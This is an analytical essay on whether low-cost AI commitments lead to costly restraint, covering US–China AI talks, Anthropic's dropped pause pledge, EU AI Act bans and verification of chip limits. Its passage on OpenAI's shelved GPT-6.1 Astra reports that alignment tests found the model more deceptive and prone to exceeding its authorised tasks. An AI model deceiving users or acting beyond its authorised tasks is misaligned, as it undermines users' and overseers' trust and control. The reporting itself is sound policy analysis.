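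Scher and colleagues want to make leaving harder, but they acknowledge that sanctions didn't stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention that the United States and China could install switches that would let each permanently disable the other's chip clusters. A government that accepted such a switch would immediately give up something valuable, so accepting it would be much better evidence of willingness than joining a chip registry. For the same reason, it is an unlikely first step.

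### Verification without a test

These proposals mostly build capacity. Past inspections suggest that even good capacity doesn't ensure governments will use it when restraint becomes costly. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the United States created an inspection agency in 1988 for the INF Treaty. That agency and its successor maintained the expertise through START and New START, but it didn't help once Russia refused inspections.

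The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is an even clearer example. It limited Iran's nuclear programme and gave international inspectors extensive access in return for sanctions relief. The United States left in 2018, partly because it thought the limits too weak. Wasil and colleagues report that Iran kept complying at first, which inspectors confirmed, but reduced its compliance as American sanctions intensified. Being able to verify Iran's compliance wasn't enough to make either government want the deal.

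Gan's model has the same gap. Even after both countries have accepted and paid for enough monitoring to make cooperation worthwhile, racing remains an equilibrium, because each country races if it expects the other to. Monitoring makes restraint possible in the model, but both countries still need another reason to choose it.

Verification may also look more effective than it is when an agreement demands little. If a registry imposes no limits, companies have little reason to hide chips from it, so complete declarations don't show that inspectors could find a secret data centre. They provide little evidence about d, the chance of detecting a determined cheater, in the condition V ≤ d(pR + B). Preparing for a ban could even make detection harder. Barnett warns that governments expecting one might stockpile chips in advance so that they could keep some outside it.

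Governments could partly test verification before agreeing to any limits. One team could try to hide a cluster of chips while another tried to find it using only the powers a treaty would grant. This would measure technical capacity better than voluntary declarations do. A harder test would be to let a rival's inspectors into a real military data centre, which would reveal some of the host's secrets even if no treaty followed. Barnett thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept such intrusive verification today, though they might if they saw it as the only way to avoid a race to catastrophe.

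## The record of low-cost AI commitments since 2023

Since 2023, governments and AI companies have made several promises without waiting for verification. These promises required little of them at the time, but AI has since become much more valuable, which makes it possible to start checking whether the promises held and whether more demanding ones followed. OpenAI's decision to hold back a finished model is a useful comparison because it was an act of restraint rather than a promise.

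| Step | What it gave up at the time | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's promise to pause, September 2023 | Very little, since its models were well short of the danger level | Dropped in February 2026 |
| US–China statement on nuclear decisions, November 2024 | Almost nothing | Still standing, with talks and an incident channel agreed but no limits on AI |
| EU bans on a few AI practices, February 2025 | Little, since few companies wanted to sell the banned systems | One ban added, while more demanding duties wait until 2027 and 2028 |
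| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The October launch of one model | Successor released in November |

### Human control over nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In a briefing published by the American Presidency Project, an American official told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before. Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary echoed the statement.

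When Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 not to give AI control over nuclear weapons, neither government gave up anything it wanted. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said neither country had been about to hand its nuclear weapons over to AI. He called human control a "straightforward proposition" and a good place to start, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). The United States had already adopted the same policy on its own in 2022.

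The promise is also almost impossible to check, because inspectors would have to examine the software inside another country's nuclear command system, which no government would allow. The chance of detecting a breach, d in the condition V ≤ d(pR + B), is therefore close to zero, and the promise can last only as long as neither leader wants to break it. That may be a long time, since leaders have their own reasons to keep control of their nuclear weapons. For the same reason, two years of apparent compliance are little evidence of either country's willingness to make a sacrifice.

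Armed forces have more use for AI in the work that leads up to a nuclear decision than in the decision itself. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) lists intelligence analysis, decision support and command and control among the military tasks that AI could improve. The Lima statement restricts none of these. In September 2026, a group of American and Chinese security experts urged both governments to prepare for a crisis in which an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network, leaving one government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked (AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026). A human would still make the decision, but perhaps in a hurry and with bad information. Limits on AI in warning and command systems would help more than the Lima statement does, but armed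 forces would have to give up uses of AI that they want.

### What US–China talks have added

The next clear step came eighteen months later, under a different American president, when the two governments agreed at a May 2026 summit in Beijing to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the proposal left out American limits on chip exports to China, the area where one side's restraint would hurt the other most.

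Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which match almost word for word. The two sides agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The main difference is that the American account uses the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

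The agreement leaves out most of what a working alert system needs. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has explained which incidents are serious enough to report. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the governments have not said who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. Bessent expected the talks to cover checks on advanced systems before release, but China's public summary did not mention such checks. As of 17 November, the two governments had not announced a date for the exchange. They do not appear to have since announced that it took place, although officials may have met privately.

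Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump said they had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Korea Times. But EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he said the same day that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain the technology.

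The best evidence that the Lima statement helped is that Lonergan thinks China's account of the September summit echoes its wording. That account affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control". The new phrase covers far more than nuclear weapons, but it is also vaguer, so a government could claim to honour it while building almost anything.

There is less evidence that the earlier talks left an institution for later ones to use. American and Chinese officials held a separate meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the 2026 talks grew out of trade negotiations, with the US Treasury in the lead. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as calling the September meeting the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism. If the Lima statement had created a forum or a group of specialists, the new talks would probably have used it.

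Other causes could explain the September agreement just as well. AI systems had become much more capable, prominent people in technology and politics had spent weeks calling for tighter rules, and Trump and Xi were already meeting regularly about trade. The two governments might have set up an incident channel even if Biden and Xi had never discussed nuclear weapons in Lima.

So far these events fit the easy-case view best. Lonergan observes that the dialogue and channel would not restrain either country's AI development and include no enforcement or verification. She compares them to Cold War confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals avoid misreading each other, and does not consider them arms control. They could still prevent an accidental war, which would be very valuable even if no limits followed.

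Some observers hope these commitments will lead to more demanding ones. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that the two governments may find it easier to agree on AI in nuclear systems than on other questions about either AI or nuclear weapons. This is plausible, but both sides may have little to give up in an area where they agree easily.

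George Chen, a consultant quoted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), thought the US and Chinese governments might begin with farm trade because it was easier than AI and chip exports, and that early results there could build trust. But when a country buys soybeans it wants anyway, that shows little about whether it would honour a limit on AI.

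There is little sign that the dialogue displaced stricter measures. Trump can point to it when critics demand them, but he opposes global rules on AI, and no stricter agreement appears to have been on offer.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels of danger and listed the safeguards each level required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level and adequate safeguards weren't ready, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

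A pause was a remote possibility in 2023. Anthropic had been selling its models for about six months, and they were well short of the level at which the policy required much stronger safeguards.

Anthropic hoped that other companies would follow. It wrote that the governance of AI risks should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable", which comes close to the stepping-stone view. Others did follow to some extent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within eight months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

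Some of these commitments later became law. GovAI describes such policies as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. This is the clearest evidence in the AI record that undemanding promises can lead to firmer requirements, because lawmakers made compulsory a specific document that companies had invented.

But lawmakers mainly adopted the documentation requirements. California requires the largest developers to publish a safety policy and follow it, but a company may change its policy as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change. A company that promised to pause could therefore remove the promise without breaking the law.

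California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a more demanding AI bill in 2024 and signed SB-53 a year later. Defenders of stricter rules might argue that companies' existing policies displaced those rules by giving him something milder to sign. But he had already rejected the stricter bill, so without SB-53 California might have had no such law at all.

### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026 without the unilateral commitment to pause. It includes recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and regular risk reports with some outside review. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors. The company had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

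Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as the result of more than two years of learning what worked and what didn't. Its main argument was that if one company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Anthropic added that the industry had not reached the agreement on risks that the company had hoped for. Firstpost reports that it also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

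The condition V ≤ pR + B helps explain the decision. No competitor had promised to stop if Anthropic stopped, so pR was close to zero, as it was for Finland and Poland under the landmine treaty. Anthropic's only incentive to keep its word was B, the damage to its reputation from breaking it. V had also grown much larger. Earlier in February 2026, the company had announced that its sales were running at about $14 billion a year, and a long pause would have put much of that at risk.

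Anthropic has a point that if a careful company pauses and its customers move to a careless one, the pause may achieve nothing or even make things worse. But this was just as true in September 2023, when Anthropic already had larger competitors. A promise to pause was useful only if it would hold once pausing became expensive, and the argument against keeping it applies to any company that pauses first. The argument also depends on Anthropic's presence at the frontier making other developers safer, which outsiders can't easily check.

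There is no public record of Anthropic pausing under the old policy, but it did carry out some of the less costly parts. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger security and extra barriers against misuse for weapons, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the next level of danger. Practice under the policy built the company's capacity to test and protect its models but did not preserve its willingness to stop.

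Anthropic's reversal resembles Lithuania's exit from the cluster munitions treaty, which Lithuania had joined hoping its neighbours would follow. Anthropic also withdrew before it had to keep its promise, much as the five countries left the landmine treaty while they were still at peace. Of the three views, the easy-case view predicts the reversal best, and competition explains it without reference to the pledge's history.

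### What the reversal cost Anthropic

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no company's safety promises were worth anything, and others asked why anyone else would make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't keep. If they are right, the reversal made future safety promises less believable, whichever company makes them.

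On 18 November 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. By the organisers' count, more than 1,000 people had signed within a week.

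The statement shows that B was not zero. Anthropic had built its reputation on safety, so it had more to lose than a company that had promised nothing. But the statement came almost nine months after the revision and one day before the company's shares began trading, and the sale went ahead. Some signers wanted faster progress, so they may have objected to the hypocrisy rather than to the loss of the pause. Criticism of this kind might discourage companies from making safety promises, since a company that never promises to pause can't be accused of breaking that promise.

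### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but news came out on 28 September that it had shelved the release. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's finding that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

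This was more costly than anything in the Lima statement. OpenAI had paid to train the model, had planned its launch, and was competing with companies that release new models every few weeks. But it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It gave up one product and perhaps a month or two of sales, and there was no sign that it had stopped developing more capable models. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

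A defender of the stepping-stone view can argue that GPT-6.1 Astra could fail only because OpenAI already had tests and standards. OpenAI published its first policy on dangerous models in December 2023, when following it required little sacrifice. In it, the company promised to stop developing any model whose risks stayed above a set level even with safeguards. If those early procedures grew into the tests that stopped Astra, an easy commitment contributed to a harder decision. Showing this would require internal records that trace the 2026 standards back to the 2023 policy, because OpenAI could have written the standards later for other reasons.

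Self-interest explains the decision about as well. Customers give AI agents access to their files, accounts and computer systems, and they have little use for an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. If such a model caused serious damage, OpenAI might face lawsuits, lose business customers and invite stricter regulation. V, the value of releasing this model, may therefore have been much lower than the value of releasing a well-behaved model with the same abilities. A harder test would be a highly profitable model that pleased customers but mainly endangered other people.

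The records of Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that an early promise doesn't reliably predict later restraint. Both promised in 2023 to stop work on a model that proved too dangerous, and both joined the Seoul pledge. Anthropic later withdrew its unilateral promise, while OpenAI held back a finished model. But this compares a rule with a single decision. Companies also don't have to announce models they decide not to release, so Anthropic may have held some back as well.

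### The European Union's bans

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is a law backed by fines, so it provides a different test from a summit statement or a company policy. Its bans on a few uses of AI took effect first, on 2 February 2025. The banned uses include social scoring (rating people by their behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment), systems that manipulate people into harmful decisions, and software that infers employees' emotions at work.

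Few European companies had a business in the practices that the EU AI Act bans, and hardly anyone would defend them. Lawmakers made exceptions for several uses that governments wanted. Police may still use live facial recognition in public places to look for kidnap victims, prevent terrorist attacks or find people suspected of serious crimes, and the law does not apply to military AI.

The AI Act's fines are highest for breaking these bans, at up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide sales. For most of the law's more demanding duties, the limit is €15 million or 3 per cent. Downs found that governments tend to attach the strongest enforcement to the environmental agreements that demand the most from them. The AI Act instead sets its heaviest penalties for breaking the rules that require most companies to give up the least, probably because lawmakers based the fines on how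 offensive they found each practice.

The more demanding duties apply to high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, assesses loans or controls medical devices. Developers have to manage risks, keep records, ensure human oversight and prove that a system meets the rules before selling it. The first of these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed the duties. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, a delay of sixteen months, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, a delay of twelve months, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

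The same amendment banned AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), so it is far too early to judge compliance.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying duties that would have affected thousands of businesses. Legislators later added a popular ban that most companies could easily accept, after users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, had produced large numbers of fake sexual images around the start of 2026. Putting the ban and the delay in the same law looks like displacement, and the ban may have made the delay easier to vote for. But it can't have been the original reason for the delay, which the Commission had proposed before the ban was part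 of the package.

The Commission said the delay was needed because the technical standards companies needed to follow the rules weren't ready. If so, the problem was a lack of capacity, and the delay might improve compliance. But companies had also complained about the expense and warned that Europe would fall behind the United States and China, which points to a lack of willingness. Both reasons probably mattered, and they are hard to separate because governments can choose how quickly to prepare.

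The early bans may have helped the later ban on nudification apps, because legislators already had a list of forbidden practices, a scale of fines and a set of regulators, and could add an entry without designing a new law. The new ban applied within a year of the Grok scandal. This supports the institutional channel, but only from one easy ban to another. Despite its experience with the early bans, the EU did not keep to its timetable for the part of its law that would cost many companies money.

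### How much three recent cases can prove

None of the three commitments has yet led a government or company to give up an AI system that it badly wanted and could have had. This counts only slightly against the stepping-stone view, because the commitments are recent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cheap commitment has a 50 per cent chance of leading to costly restraint within twenty years, spread evenly over that period. The three commitments are about two and a half years old on average, so each would have had about a 6 per cent chance of leading to costly restraint by now, and the chance that none had would be about 82 per cent. Someone who had thought this version of the stepping-stone view and the view that cheap commitments never lead to costly restraint equally likely should now give the stepping-stone version a probability of about 45 per cent.

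The answer depends heavily on how soon the later steps should be expected. If the process normally took five years instead of twenty, the chance of seeing no costly restraint so far would be 42 per cent, and the same person's confidence should fall to about 30 per cent. The ozone treaties were tightened within a few years, but the chemical weapons ban came two decades after the biological one. AI develops so fast that a twenty-year process might finish too late to matter, even if it works.

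The calculation also treats the cases as independent, but the same race between a few companies and two countries affects all of them, as does the Trump administration's opposition to global rules. A change of government in Washington or a serious accident could alter several outcomes at once. These commitments are also among the best known, and companies and officials may have kept or abandoned many smaller ones without attracting attention.

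Anthropic's reversal is the most informative of these events because it is the only one in which a promise clearly became harder to keep and the outcome is already known. But it involved one company acting alone. A verifiable pledge that also bound its main competitors would have given Anthropic another reason to keep its promise. The EU's postponed duties will provide another test, since European governments must either let them begin on 2 December 2027 or delay them again.
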